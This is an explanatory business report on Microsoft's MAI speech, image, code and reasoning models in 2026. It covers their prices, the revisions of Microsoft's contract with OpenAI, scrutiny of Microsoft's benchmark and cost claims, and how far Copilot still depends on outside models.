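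In July, Microsoft AI said that using MAI-Image-2.5 in PowerPoint cut its GPU costs by up to 84% compared with GPT-Image-2. Yet developers paid $47 per million image tokens for Microsoft's model and $30 for OpenAI's, at least in April. The tokens may not be equivalent, but there is no sign that customers saved anything close to 84%.

### How prices moved

MAI-Image-2-Efficient came out on April 14, only 12 days after the launch. At about $20 for 1,000 pictures, it matched Imagen 4 Fast, the cheapest of the Google models at their normal rates. Microsoft then extended its range in both directions:

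| Model | Date in 2026 | Price | Compared with the April model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAI-Image-2-Efficient | April 14 | $19.50 per million image tokens | 41% lower |
| MAI-Image-2.5 | June 2 | $47 per million image tokens | 42% higher |
| MAI-Image-2.5-Flash | June 2 | $19.50 per million image tokens | 41% lower |
| MAI-Image-2.5-Pro | July 23 | $106 per million image tokens | More than three times as high |
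| MAI-Voice-2 | June 2 | About $22 per million characters | Unchanged |
| MAI-Voice-2-Flash | July 23 | $15 per million characters | 32% lower |
| MAI-Transcribe-2 | September 3 | $0.10 per hour, limited offer | 72% lower |
| MAI-Transcribe-2-Streaming | October 1 | $0.54 per hour, limited offer | 50% higher, but for live speech |

Microsoft said that Flash, at $15, was 32% cheaper than MAI-Voice-2, which implies that MAI-Voice-2 cost about $22. LabIndex's *MAI Multimodal Stack (Transcribe / Voice / Image)* also gives $22, and lists MAI-Transcribe-1.5 at the old price of $0.36 per hour. LabIndex is not fully reliable, because its image prices disagree with those Microsoft AI published in June. If its transcription price is right, customers got a model four times as fast for the same price.

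Microsoft cut its transcription price sharply in September with MAI-Transcribe-2. Transcribing 1,000 hours of meetings had cost $360 in April and now cost $100, which Microsoft AI called "the best price on the market". According to Channel Insider's *Microsoft Unveils MAI-Transcribe-2 for Faster, Cheaper Transcription*, Microsoft contrasted the new price with prices of up to $0.36 per hour. Microsoft had also charged $0.36 per hour for MAI-Transcribe-1.

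Among dedicated transcription services, Microsoft now undercut its two largest competitors. OpenAI's later price list has gpt-transcribe at $0.27 per hour, and Google's 24-hour service cost $0.14 even with the largest discount. But Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite would still have been cheaper than Microsoft's model, at about $0.065, if Google had kept its March prices. The claim of "the best price on the market" is therefore doubtful, although Microsoft's model is more accurate and the Flash-Lite figure is an estimate.

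The offer lasts only until the end of 2026, and eWeek reported that Microsoft had not disclosed what the price would be after that. This matters most to a company choosing a supplier for several years. If the price returned to $0.36 an hour, a broadcaster that transcribes 10,000 hours a year would pay $3,600 in 2027 instead of $1,000.

For live speech, Microsoft AI charges $0.54 per hour, also for a limited time. OpenAI's live models cost $0.017 per minute, or $1.02 per hour, so Microsoft's price is about half as much. Using both of Microsoft's models on the same meeting, for live captions and speaker labels, costs $0.64 per hour.

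Microsoft's recent claims about image prices rely more on quality. In September, Microsoft AI said that MAI-Image-2.6 had "the best price-per-Elo performance in the world", without stating a price or a formula. Dividing a price by an Elo rating doesn't produce a meaningful number, because only the gaps between ratings matter and the starting point is arbitrary. If one model costs $40 and is rated 1,200, and another costs $30 and is rated 1,000, the second is cheaper per point, at 3 cents against 3.3. Subtracting 800 from both ratings doesn't change the predictions about which pictures people will prefer, but it makes the first model cheaper per point, at 10 cents against 15.

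Microsoft AI, citing Artificial Analysis, says MAI-Image-2.7 costs 20% as much as GPT Image 2.6. It doesn't say which GPT Image 2.6 setting this refers to, but it is probably the maximum one, which MAI-Image-2.7 narrowly beat in the editing ranking. If so, customers can edit pictures about equally well for a fifth of the price, a much better deal relative to OpenAI than MAI-Transcribe-1 offered in April. The saving would be smaller against OpenAI's lower settings, which should cost less.

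## Why did Microsoft build its own models when it could use OpenAI's?

Microsoft wanted models that were cheaper to run in its own products, and it wanted to stop depending on OpenAI for technology it considered essential. Until October 2025, its contract with OpenAI also barred it from pursuing artificial general intelligence on its own. The contract did not stop it from building speech and image models, so the end of the ban explains Microsoft's plans for language models better than it explains the April 2026 release.

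### The deal with OpenAI

In July 2019, Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, then a young research laboratory. OpenAI (2019) said it needed a lot of money for computing and would rather license some of its technology than build a product. Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and its "preferred partner for commercializing new AI technologies" (Microsoft, 2019).

The licence covered what OpenAI called "pre-AGI technologies". OpenAI uses "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, though the term has no agreed definition.

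Microsoft invested another $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023, according to Quartz (2026). Piedmont Exedra (2026) reported that Nadella, testifying in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, said Microsoft supplied money, cloud computing and custom-built supercomputers. In return, he said, it received a licence to sell products based on OpenAI's technology, a share of the profits and the right to place 20 of its employees inside OpenAI.

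The deal also held back Microsoft's own research. Nadella testified that the company could not build two supercomputers, one for itself and one for OpenAI, so it diverted scarce computing power from its own AI teams. GeekWire reported that he called the result "a massive dependency on OpenAI". In a 2022 internal email, he had written that he didn't want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. IBM licensed the operating system for its personal computer from Microsoft in the early 1980s, and Microsoft ended up with the more profitable part of the business.

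### What the contract ruled out

Microsoft's access to OpenAI's technology depended partly on OpenAI's judgment. Under a clause from 2019, OpenAI's board could cut Microsoft off by determining that OpenAI had achieved AGI, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030*. In 2023 the companies agreed that Microsoft's exclusive rights would also end if the board determined that OpenAI's AI could earn the maximum profit OpenAI's investors were entitled to, which was then $92 billion for Microsoft. The AI did not have to earn the money first, but Microsoft had to approve the method of calculation.

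Microsoft's contract with OpenAI also restricted the models Microsoft could build itself. The Decoder cites a Wall Street Journal report that Microsoft could not develop AGI on its own until 2030. The Next Web's *Microsoft just shipped the clearest signal yet* dates the ban to the original agreement, but neither company mentioned a ban in its 2019 announcement, so a later contract may have introduced it.

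Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’*, also reported a cap on the computing power Microsoft could use to train a model, but did not say how high it was. By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six calculations per parameter for each token of training text. Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ calculations, the same as training one with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. Under such a cap, once Microsoft reached the limit, it could train a larger model only by using less text.

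Microsoft could still pursue large projects. In 2024, The Information reported that Microsoft was training a language model called MAI-1 with roughly 500 billion parameters, compared with more than a trillion for OpenAI's GPT-4.

The old terms were even less of an obstacle to speech and image models. Microsoft had been developing image and voice software under those terms, according to Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025), and it released MAI-Voice-1 two months before the terms changed. VentureBeat was therefore wrong to say that the new contract made all three models possible, though the contract may have made Microsoft willing to spend more on them.

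### The revision of October 2025

By mid-2025 both companies wanted a different contract. OpenAI needed Microsoft's approval to restructure its for-profit business, and it was buying computing power from other companies. Microsoft wanted to remove the AGI clause and keep its rights beyond 2030, and it used its veto as leverage.

Microsoft and OpenAI signed a new agreement and each published the same announcement of it on October 28, 2025. Its central sentence is "Microsoft can now independently pursue AGI alone or in partnership with third parties" (Microsoft, 2025; OpenAI, 2025). The older terms in the table come from press reports and from a January statement in which Microsoft (2025) said its contract ran through 2030.

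| Subject | Before | From October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's own work on AGI | Barred until 2030 | Allowed |
| Computing used to train a model | Capped | Capped only if Microsoft uses OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before OpenAI declares it, and at a much higher level |
| Rights to OpenAI's models and products | Through 2030, but not after AGI | Through 2032, including after AGI |
| Who decides that AGI exists | OpenAI's board | OpenAI, but an independent panel must verify it |
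| OpenAI's purchases of computing | Microsoft had a right of first refusal | No such right, but OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services |

Microsoft also supported the restructuring and came out of it with about 27% of OpenAI's for-profit company, a stake worth around $135 billion.

A term of its agreement with OpenAI gave Microsoft a reason to train its own researchers. Microsoft has rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods only through 2030, or until the panel verifies AGI if that happens sooner. Its rights to the finished models, including their trained parameters, last through 2032. In 2031, Microsoft could therefore have the right to run a new OpenAI model but not to know how OpenAI made it.

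Suleyman told VentureBeat that the renegotiation took place "back in September". He was probably thinking of September 11, when the companies announced a non-binding memorandum of understanding. OpenAI (2025) said the two sides were still working on the final terms. In June 2026, Suleyman dated the new contract to October, according to Gizmodo.

### A team, then a reorganisation

Microsoft had hired Suleyman in March 2024 for a different job, running its consumer products (Nadella, 2024, *Mustafa Suleyman, DeepMind and Inflection Co-founder, joins Microsoft to lead Copilot*). He brought colleagues from his previous company, Inflection, including Karén Simonyan. Microsoft also paid $650 million for rights to Inflection's technology.

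On November 6, 2025, nine days after Microsoft announced the new contract, Suleyman introduced the MAI Superintelligence Team in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025). He became its leader and Simonyan its chief scientist. Superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds human performance. Suleyman said his team would build a "humanist" kind that stayed under human control and might help in areas such as medical diagnosis and clean energy.

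By the April launch, he was describing the goal in more commercial terms. He told The Verge that superintelligence was really about whether models could deliver "product value" for the millions of businesses that rely on Microsoft (Field, 2026, *Microsoft’s new ‘superintelligence’ game plan is all about business*). A good transcription model counts as progress towards superintelligence under that definition, but hardly under the usual one.

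The second change came on March 17, 2026, when Microsoft combined its consumer and business Copilot teams under Jacob Andreou, a former Snap executive. Andreou now reported to Nadella, and Suleyman kept only a secondary role in overseeing his work. In his memo to staff, published with Nadella's in *Announcing Copilot leadership update*, Suleyman wrote that the change would let him "focus all my energy on our Superintelligence efforts" and deliver world-class models over the next five years.

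Reuters' *Microsoft rejigs Copilot teams, freeing up AI chief for superintelligence push* (2026) attributed the change to Microsoft's rush to improve Copilot and get more people to use it. Only about 3% of Microsoft 365 business subscribers were paying for Copilot three years after its commercial launch, according to Law's *Microsoft Overhauls Copilot Leadership to Drive Enterprise Adoption* (2026). Fortune (2026) instead took Suleyman's move as a sign that Microsoft was getting more serious about its own models.

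These explanations are compatible, because weak sales were a reason to give Copilot a full-time leader whatever Suleyman did next. He told The Verge he had been preparing for the change for up to nine months, which would mean he started before the new OpenAI contract.

The April release came only 16 days after the reorganisation, so the new structure can't have produced the models. MAI-Voice-1 also predates the Superintelligence team, so The Next Web's description of all three models as the team's first public output is right only for the other two. Suleyman's focus on the team did not last long. *Microsoft 2.5* (Foley, 2026) reports that Ali Farhadi, whom Microsoft had hired from the Allen Institute for AI, was leading it by August.

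### Self-sufficiency

Suleyman's main argument was that "Microsoft needs to be self-sufficient in AI." He told Business Insider this after the new contract, in an interview quoted in Windows Central's *OpenAI may have just handed Microsoft the keys to the AI kingdom*. He repeated the point to the Financial Times in February 2026, according to OODA Loop's *Mustafa Suleyman plots AI ‘self-sufficiency’ as Microsoft loosens OpenAI ties*.

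In the VentureBeat interview, he presented this more as insurance, saying Microsoft would be able to supply its own leading models "if Microsoft ever needs it".

Microsoft had a serious scare in November 2023, when OpenAI, its most important AI supplier, nearly collapsed. Microsoft had committed $13 billion to the company by then. OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and hundreds of employees said they would leave. Microsoft offered jobs to all of them, and the board reinstated Altman five days after firing him.

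A company can also license a model without understanding how it works. The Decoder, citing The Information, reported that OpenAI shared information selectively, making it hard for Microsoft's teams to understand techniques such as "chain of thought", in which a model works through intermediate steps before answering. Suleyman reportedly complained to OpenAI's chief technology officer that the company was not meeting its obligations.

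The October contract weakens this argument somewhat. Microsoft secured access to OpenAI's models for two more years and no longer risked losing it if OpenAI declared AGI. If Microsoft had only feared being cut off, it could have slowed its own research after signing. Instead it set up a new team, which suggests it was also thinking about costs and about what would happen after 2032.

Suleyman has been inconsistent about how advanced Microsoft's models need to be. In April 2025 he told CNBC that the strategy was to stay three to six months behind the leaders because that was cheaper, though he called long-term self-sufficiency "mission-critical", according to NBC San Diego. A year later, in Bloomberg's *Microsoft Aims to Create Large Cutting-Edge AI Models By 2027* (2026), he said "We must deliver the absolute frontier" and set a target of 2027. But that same week, in Semafor's *Microsoft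 doesn’t mind following the leader on AI* (Albergotti, 2026), he described "an enormous advantage in being just behind the frontier".

He said the advantage was that Microsoft could use preview versions of the world's best models in its own development work. Albergotti saw some "cope" in this, but thought that trailing slightly could be a smart strategy while chips and energy were scarce. Using the previews also meant that Microsoft relied partly on OpenAI's models to become independent.

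### Lower running costs

Both March memos mention "COGS", or cost of goods sold. For an AI product, this is mostly what the company spends on computing each time someone uses it. Nadella listed lowering COGS as one of the aims of the new models. Suleyman wrote that Microsoft needed such savings to serve AI "at the immense scale required in the coming years".

Microsoft had earlier hoped that Arrakis, a more efficient model OpenAI was developing, would make its Bing chatbot cheaper to run. After Arrakis failed, Microsoft began building cheaper models of its own, including the Phi family, The Decoder reported. OpenAI could decide which models to develop, and a model that suited Bing's budget was not necessarily its priority.

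Running costs are also the reason that best fits the three April models. Each does a narrow task that Microsoft's products perform very often. Copilot and Teams transcribe speech, Copilot reads text aloud, and Bing and PowerPoint generate pictures. A specialised model can do this work with less computing than a large general-purpose one. If a new model saved 5 cents of computing per hour of audio, for example, transcribing 100 million hours of Teams meetings would cost $5 million less. Suleyman called MAI-Transcribe-1 a "huge cost-saving" for Microsoft in the interview with The Verge, but he based this on his vague claim about GPU costs.

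Such savings grow with use, so if few people pay for Copilot, making each conversation cheaper won't raise Microsoft's profits much until more people do.

### Investors' doubts

VentureBeat called the models Suleyman's "first answer" to pressure from investors, who wanted to see revenue from the hundreds of billions of dollars that Microsoft was spending on AI infrastructure. The company's shares had just had their worst quarter since the 2008 financial crisis.

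That may help explain why Microsoft emphasized price and efficiency so much when it presented the models. It is a poor explanation of why Microsoft built them, because both speech models already existed less than a month into that quarter. VentureBeat also drew the connection itself. Suleyman wrote about costs in his memo but not about the share price, and Microsoft gave no estimate of what the models would earn or save.

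### Did ten people build a speech model?

Suleyman told VentureBeat that ten people had built "the audio model" (MAI-Transcribe-1, as his interview with The Verge makes clear) and that the image team had fewer than ten. He contrasted this approach with that of Meta, which had reportedly offered top researchers pay packages of $100 million to $200 million.

The count covers only the people who designed and trained the model. Suleyman told The Verge that they were free of bureaucracy because a surrounding team handled other work, including managing suppliers and finding data to download. Contractors recorded themselves on busy streets and with children running around, while other speakers recorded in sound booths. People also had to produce or check the human-curated transcripts. For MAI-Image-2, Microsoft also relied on its web crawler, image suppliers and safety testers.

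Suleyman's figures exclude these people and the engineers who run Microsoft's data centres. He did not say how large the surrounding team was. He described to VentureBeat rooms of "50 or 60 people" writing software with AI tools, which suggests that the wider organisation was several times the size of either modelling team.

The number of staff is a weak guide to cost, although VentureBeat concluded that such small teams "dramatically improve the economics" of AI. Ten researchers on packages like the ones Meta reportedly offered would cost $1 billion to $2 billion, and Microsoft did not disclose what its teams earned or how much it spent on computing and data. The team sizes do suggest that a few specialists can design a competitive speech or image model if a very large company provides everything else.

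### Partner or competitor?

"Nothing's changing with the OpenAI partnership," Suleyman said at the launch. He expected it to last until at least 2032 and described Microsoft as "a platform of platforms" that also offers models from Anthropic. In a joint statement a few weeks earlier, the two companies had called their partnership "strong and central," and Microsoft had said that OpenAI's latest funding did not change the October terms.

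VentureBeat called the release the most concrete evidence yet that Microsoft intended to compete directly with OpenAI. The Next Web wrote that Microsoft was quietly dismantling the idea that it needed OpenAI to compete in AI. GeekWire was more cautious, describing the release as an effort to gain "more control over its own destiny".

Suleyman's description of the contract was accurate on April 2, though the companies amended the contract on April 27. The reporters were also right about the market, because a developer who chose MAI-Transcribe-1 in Foundry over an OpenAI transcription model was a customer OpenAI had lost to its own partner. But Microsoft owned more than a quarter of OpenAI and sold it a great deal of computing, so it had reason to limit the damage.

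*Microsoft Seeks AI Self-Sufficiency Through New Foundation Models* (2026), from the research firm Gartner, concluded that Microsoft was reducing its reliance on OpenAI and ultimately wanted to serve businesses that prefer a single supplier. It advised the people who run software products to use several suppliers anyway.

The advice is sensible, and Microsoft was following it too. But buying both OpenAI's and Microsoft's models through Foundry only partly follows it. A call centre could switch if one model got worse or more expensive, but it would lose both if Azure failed or Microsoft changed Foundry's terms. To protect itself, it would need a tested alternative outside Azure, such as a copy of Whisper on its own computers.

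### What speech and pictures show about language models

A voice assistant typically uses one model to transcribe the question, a language model to work out an answer, and a third model to read it aloud. The Next Web noted that MAI-Transcribe-1 and MAI-Voice-1 could handle the first and last steps without OpenAI. Customers still had to choose a language model for the middle step, and Microsoft depended on OpenAI mainly for language models.

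VentureBeat made the same objection, arguing that building a leading language model is far harder and takes much more data and computing than anything in the April release. A transcription model learns from recordings with known correct transcripts, and its mistakes are easy to count, whereas a language model has to write software, analyse contracts and answer questions that may have no single correct answer. Success at transcription shows that a team can collect data and train a model well, but not that it can teach a model to reason.

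Suleyman's remark to VentureBeat that Microsoft was "a top three lab just under OpenAI and Gemini" is therefore too broad. It fits MAI-Image-2, which ranked third among image model families on Arena, but Microsoft had no comparable result for language models. EMARKETER's *Microsoft signals AI self-reliance with homegrown models MAI-1, MAI-Voice-1* described MAI-1-preview, from August 2025, as Microsoft's first language model built entirely in-house. In November 2025, Suleyman said that leading models were still "a good year or two" away.

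He answered the objection more directly in June, when he called Microsoft's speech, image and other models "the basic building blocks of a superintelligence", according to eWeek's *Microsoft AI CEO*. A system that sees, hears and speaks does need such models, but that doesn't show that Microsoft could build the hardest part of a superintelligence.

Microsoft had no leading language model in April, but it had given much of its computing power to OpenAI and had worked under a cap on training until six months before, so this didn't prove that it couldn't make one. Suleyman said at the launch that building large enough GPU clusters would take several years. Speech and image models were probably what his teams could finish in the meantime. The June release of MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft's first reasoning model, was a more relevant test. Microsoft designed it to compete more on cost than on raw ability,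 according to Axios' *Microsoft debuts Scout agent, homegrown reasoning model* (2026).

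## Has Microsoft come to depend less on OpenAI since the launch?

Microsoft depends less on OpenAI's models than it did in April 2026, but the change is mainly in narrow tasks such as making pictures and suggesting code. Copilot still uses language models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and Microsoft has not disclosed how much of the work its own models do. Microsoft also depends on OpenAI for revenue, and OpenAI appears to have become a bigger customer.

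### The contract of April 27

The two companies amended their contract 25 days after the launch. This amendment was at least their third since the start of 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026). Microsoft and OpenAI (2026) published the same list of terms.

Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. Microsoft's own supply is as secure as before, but Amazon or Google could now get a similar licence, so a good model of its own is more valuable to Microsoft as a way to stand out.

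OpenAI may now sell all its products through any cloud provider. Under the terms Microsoft announced in October 2025, OpenAI's programming interface, which developers use to build its models into their software, had to stay on Azure. New products must still appear on Azure first, unless Microsoft can't and doesn't want to support them. The change frees OpenAI more than Microsoft. For example, a bank that keeps its data with Amazon can now get OpenAI's models there, so it has one less reason to open an Azure account.

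Much of this was already happening. Foley (2026) notes in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* that in February Amazon became the exclusive outside distributor of OpenAI Frontier, a platform for managing AI agents, and said it planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. Microsoft suggested it might dispute the deal but took no legal action.

Microsoft also stopped paying OpenAI a share of its revenue, which makes it cheaper to keep depending on OpenAI. Suppose Microsoft sells access to an OpenAI model for $100, spends $50 on computing and used to pay OpenAI $20. Its profit rises from $30 to $50. A Microsoft model that sold for the same price and needed only $40 of computing would earn $60, which is twice the old profit on the OpenAI model but only a fifth more than the new profit.

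OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 at the same percentage, up to a total cap. The companies have not published the percentage or the cap. The payments no longer depend on whether OpenAI achieves AGI, which makes Microsoft's income steadier. Microsoft also remains a major shareholder, so it recovers a little of what it loses when OpenAI sells through a competitor.

Wes Miller, an analyst at Directions on Microsoft, the research firm where Foley works, saw the deal as an admission that neither company was clearly in the lead any more, while his colleague David Berry thought Microsoft had the better position. Berry argued that Microsoft can offer whichever models are best, while OpenAI has to be the best to attract cloud providers. Amazon's $50 billion suggests that OpenAI had little trouble attracting them. Berry's point about Microsoft's choice of models is stronger, since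 Microsoft was already buying from Anthropic.

### Where Microsoft uses its own models

Microsoft has put MAI models into many of its products, but it has announced some rollouts more clearly than it has confirmed them:

| Product | MAI model | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot Daily and Podcasts | MAI-Voice-1 | In use since August 2025 |
| Copilot Audio Expressions | MAI-Image-1, for the pictures | In use before the April launch |
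| Bing | MAI-Image-2 | In use by April 29, 2026 |
| PowerPoint | MAI-Image-2, later MAI-Image-2.5 | In use by April 29, 2026 |
| Copilot Voice Mode and dictation | MAI-Transcribe-1 | Announced as in use on April 2, but Copilot's rollout was unfinished on April 29 |
| Teams | MAI-Transcribe-1 | Under way in April, completion unconfirmed |
| OneDrive | MAI-Image-2.5 | Rollout began in June 2026 |
| Dynamics 365 Contact Center | MAI-Voice-2-Flash | In use by July 2026 |
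| GitHub Copilot | MAI-Code-1-Flash | In use by July 2026, as one choice among several |
| Excel | MAI-Code-1-Flash | In use by July 2026, for common tasks |

The entry for Audio Expressions, a Copilot feature that turns text into expressive speech, rests on a secondary source, systems-analysis.ru's *MAI (Microsoft)*.

Microsoft's own statements conflict on whether Copilot was already using MAI-Transcribe-1 in April. At the launch, the company said it was. On its April 29 earnings call, Microsoft told investors that the image model was powering Bing and PowerPoint, but that "we are working towards having Transcribe-1 power transcription in Copilot and Teams". Both statements could be true if the transcription model had reached only some Copilot features or users by then. The image model's rollout to Bing and PowerPoint can be counted as finished in April, but the transcription model's rollout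 to Teams cannot.

Even less evidence is available for Dragon Copilot, Microsoft's assistant for doctors, which drafts notes from conversations with patients. On the July earnings call, Nadella said Microsoft's healthcare tools had handled 28 million patient encounters in a quarter, but he did not say whose models transcribed them. If MAI-Transcribe models do that work, it would be one of their most demanding uses, because a wrong drug name in a medical record can hurt someone.

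A new model reduces Microsoft's dependence on OpenAI only if it replaces one of OpenAI's. This is the case for images, since Bing's image generator was originally built on OpenAI's DALL-E and Microsoft measured its savings in PowerPoint against GPT-Image-2. The case for speech is less clear, because Microsoft had its own transcription service and hundreds of synthetic voices long before it had MAI models. In July, Microsoft (2026) reported that MAI-Voice-2-Flash had cut GPU costs in Dynamics 365 by 89%, but didn't name the model it replaced. A fall that large suggests the old model was much bigger, and it may well have been OpenAI's. If it was an older Microsoft voice, the change did not make Microsoft less dependent on OpenAI.

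### Customers outside Microsoft

The advertising group WPP was one of the first businesses to use MAI-Image-2, and Microsoft included its praise for the model in the launch announcement. Such announcements rarely include criticism from customers, and the endorsement doesn't show how many of WPP's campaigns use the model or whether WPP dropped another supplier.

Microsoft has not published how many customers use MAI models. In July it had 100,000 Foundry customers, and the number building with models from several providers had grown fivefold since the start of the year. This helps Microsoft depend less on OpenAI as a seller of models, since fewer of its customers need OpenAI in particular. But Nadella's example was the clothing company Levi Strauss, which uses models from OpenAI and Anthropic to run more than 1,000 agents.

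### The first reasoning model

On June 2, Suleyman (2026) announced seven models in *Building a hill-climbing machine* and said Microsoft was building "a superintelligence lab". Five handled speech or images. The other two were language models, the kind Microsoft mainly needed from OpenAI. MAI-Thinking-1 was a reasoning model, and MAI-Code-1-Flash was a small model for writing software.

MAI-Thinking-1 has about a trillion parameters but uses only 35 billion for each token. Lockwood describes the design as a mixture of experts, in which parts of the network are divided into 512 smaller networks, or "experts", and the model selects eight of them for each token. Storing all the parameters takes about two terabytes of memory at two bytes each, but the computation for each token is closer to that of a 35-billion-parameter model.

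According to The AI Economy's *Microsoft's MAI Slate Just Became a Real Portfolio*, Suleyman said that independent human raters preferred the model to Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 for search. He also said it matched Anthropic's larger Opus 4.6 with a score of 53% on SWE-bench Pro, a test that uses problems from real software projects. He reported a score of 97% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for American high-school students.

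The mathematics score is the weakest evidence. The competition has only 30 questions, so 97% means the model missed about one. The questions had also been online since February 2025, and IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, puts the model's training data cut-off at July 2025, so the model may have seen them with their answers. Microsoft could have filtered them out, and there is no evidence of cheating, but a competition held after the cut-off would have been a better test. The raters' preference is more useful because it comes from people outside Microsoft, although it covers only search.

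MAI-Thinking-1 launched in private preview, so Microsoft chose who could use it. IntuitionLabs lists a starting price of $2 per million input tokens and $8 per million output tokens. Constellation Research's *Why Microsoft AI's approach is right time, right place* describes Microsoft as "playing catch-up" in general-purpose models but considers its approach sensible.

MAI-Code-1-Flash went into wide use sooner. By late July, millions of developers had tried it in GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's assistant for programmers. Microsoft says they accepted more of its suggestions and that it used 10% fewer tokens in the median case, but doesn't name the model used for comparison. In Excel, the company says, the quality was comparable to GPT-5.6's for the most common tasks, at much lower cost. A small model is most likely to be enough for those tasks, such as totaling a column, but a user who wants an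 error traced through dozens of linked worksheets might still need OpenAI's best model.

### A better base model than OpenAI's?

At a staff meeting in October, Suleyman said that Microsoft's new MAI-Base-2 outperformed the base model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and took a quarter as much computing to train, according to a Business Insider account relayed in 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人：自研模型MAI-Base-2性能超OpenAI同类，算力仅其四分之一* (2026). MAI-Base-2 has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 80 billion for each token, more than twice as many as MAI-Thinking-1.

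A base model is the product of the first and usually most expensive stage of training, in which a network learns to predict text and other data. The tests Suleyman described measured how well the models recognize and predict patterns in such data. Developers then train the base model further to follow instructions, reason through problems and use tools. A laboratory with a better base model can still produce a worse assistant if its later training is weaker. So the claim, if true, means Microsoft has caught up in one stage of training.

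Outsiders can't check the result, because Microsoft ran the comparison in private, using technical information about OpenAI's models that it has through the partnership. That also makes the result odd evidence of independence, since few other companies could have learned how their model compared with a rival's unreleased base model. If Microsoft's access to OpenAI's research ends in 2030 as planned, it will have to judge its progress against finished products, as other companies do.

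The comparison was also with a model that OpenAI was already replacing. A month later, Microsoft was measuring its products against the GPT-6 series.

### Seven more models in November

On November 17, Microsoft AI released another seven models, with claims that were mostly about getting nearly the same quality for less money:

| Microsoft model | Compared with | Quality, according to Microsoft | Relative price |
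|---|---|---|---|
| MAI Code 2 | OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol | 98% | About 40% |
| MAI Code 2 | Anthropic's Opus 5.5 | 96% | 5% |
| MAI Code 2 Flash | OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna | Equal | 65% |
| MAI Code 2 Flash | Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 | Equal | 20% |
| MAI Cyber 2 Flash | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | Better, on one security test | Under 2% per task |

The first two rows imply that Opus 5.5 costs eight times as much as GPT-6.1 Sol and is only about 2% better at coding. A customer who accepts Microsoft's figures would therefore probably choose between MAI Code 2 and Sol, and the 5% in the second row matters less than it looks.

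Even a small difference in quality can use up much of the saving. Suppose a company gives each model 1,000 programming tasks. Sol costs $1 per task and completes 600, while MAI Code 2 costs 40 cents per task and completes 588. Using MAI Code 2 saves the company $600 but leaves it with 12 more failures, a saving of $50 per extra failure. That is worthwhile if a programmer can finish each failed task in a quarter of an hour, but not if it takes an afternoon.

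These are all Microsoft's own comparisons, and no independent results appear to confirm them yet. The security figures need particular care. In July, Nadella said the previous security model, MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, did better than Anthropic's much larger Mythos at half the cost "when combined with our multi-agent security harness". A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, divides up the work and checks the results. Unless Mythos had the same harness, the test can't show how much of the advantage came from Microsoft's model and how much from the harness.

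The November release did not include a new general reasoning model, and Microsoft AI's website still offered MAI-Thinking-1, five months after its debut. Microsoft had moved quickly on speech, image and code models, but more slowly on the kind of model that could replace OpenAI's for most tasks in Copilot.

### Which models run Copilot?

Microsoft first reduced Copilot's reliance on OpenAI by paying for Anthropic's models. In the summer of 2025, customers complained that Copilot was unreliable and poor at automating work in Excel and PowerPoint. Charles Lamanna, who now runs Office and Copilot, proposed the change to Nadella. "At the time, that was heresy," he told The Information, as quoted by Michael Parekh (2026) in *AI: Microsoft's Copilot evolving to 'a Costco of AI'*.

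Copilot used to send tasks from Word, Excel, PowerPoint and Outlook only to OpenAI's models. Now a program called a router examines each task and sends it to a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Microsoft. In February 2026, Neowin's *Microsoft aims to reduce dependency on OpenAI* reported that OpenAI's models still powered core features of Microsoft's products, and 凤凰网 reported in October that Copilot still used them.

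Nadella told investors in July that this arrangement also protects the business, "because every model is substitutable". The router makes it easier to replace a model, but the replacement has to be good enough. If OpenAI's models became unavailable, Copilot could probably keep making pictures and handling simple spreadsheet requests with MAI models, but it would need Anthropic's models for its hardest tasks. In that sense, Microsoft depends less on OpenAI but still depends on outside laboratories.

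Microsoft has not disclosed how much of Copilot runs on its own models. The closest figure is that "millions" of GitHub Copilot's 50 million users had used MAI-Code-1-Flash. If "millions" means five million, that is one user in ten, and some of them may have used the model only once.

A share of requests could be misleading too. For example, 70 of every 100 requests might be simple, need 1,000 tokens each and go to a Microsoft model, while the other 30 need 20,000 tokens each and go to OpenAI or Anthropic. Microsoft could then truthfully say that its models handled 70% of requests, although they produced only about 10% of the tokens. To judge Microsoft's dependence, investors would need to know both shares and, ideally, how the quality of answers changes when the router can't use an outside model.

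Microsoft has a growing reason to use its own models. It is moving customers from a fixed fee per employee towards charges based on use, and the number of Copilot customers paying that way grew more than 75% in the quarter to September, according to *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026). If the charge for a task stays the same, Microsoft keeps more of it by using a cheaper model.

On the same call, the company promoted Copilot Fusion, which it said matches the quality of leading models while running up to 40% faster and costing up to 77% less. AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings* reports that Nadella gave slightly different figures when he answered questions, 45% faster and 75% cheaper, and cited a coding test in which Fusion came second or third. He also stressed that customers could choose among leading outside models, free-to-download ones and MAI models, which suggests that Microsoft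 expects to keep using other companies' models.

### OpenAI as a customer

Microsoft also depends on OpenAI to buy its computing. At the end of 2025, Microsoft had $625 billion of unfulfilled cloud orders, and Foley reports that 45% of them, or about $281 billion, came from OpenAI. If OpenAI couldn't pay, Microsoft would be left with data centres it had built for OpenAI.

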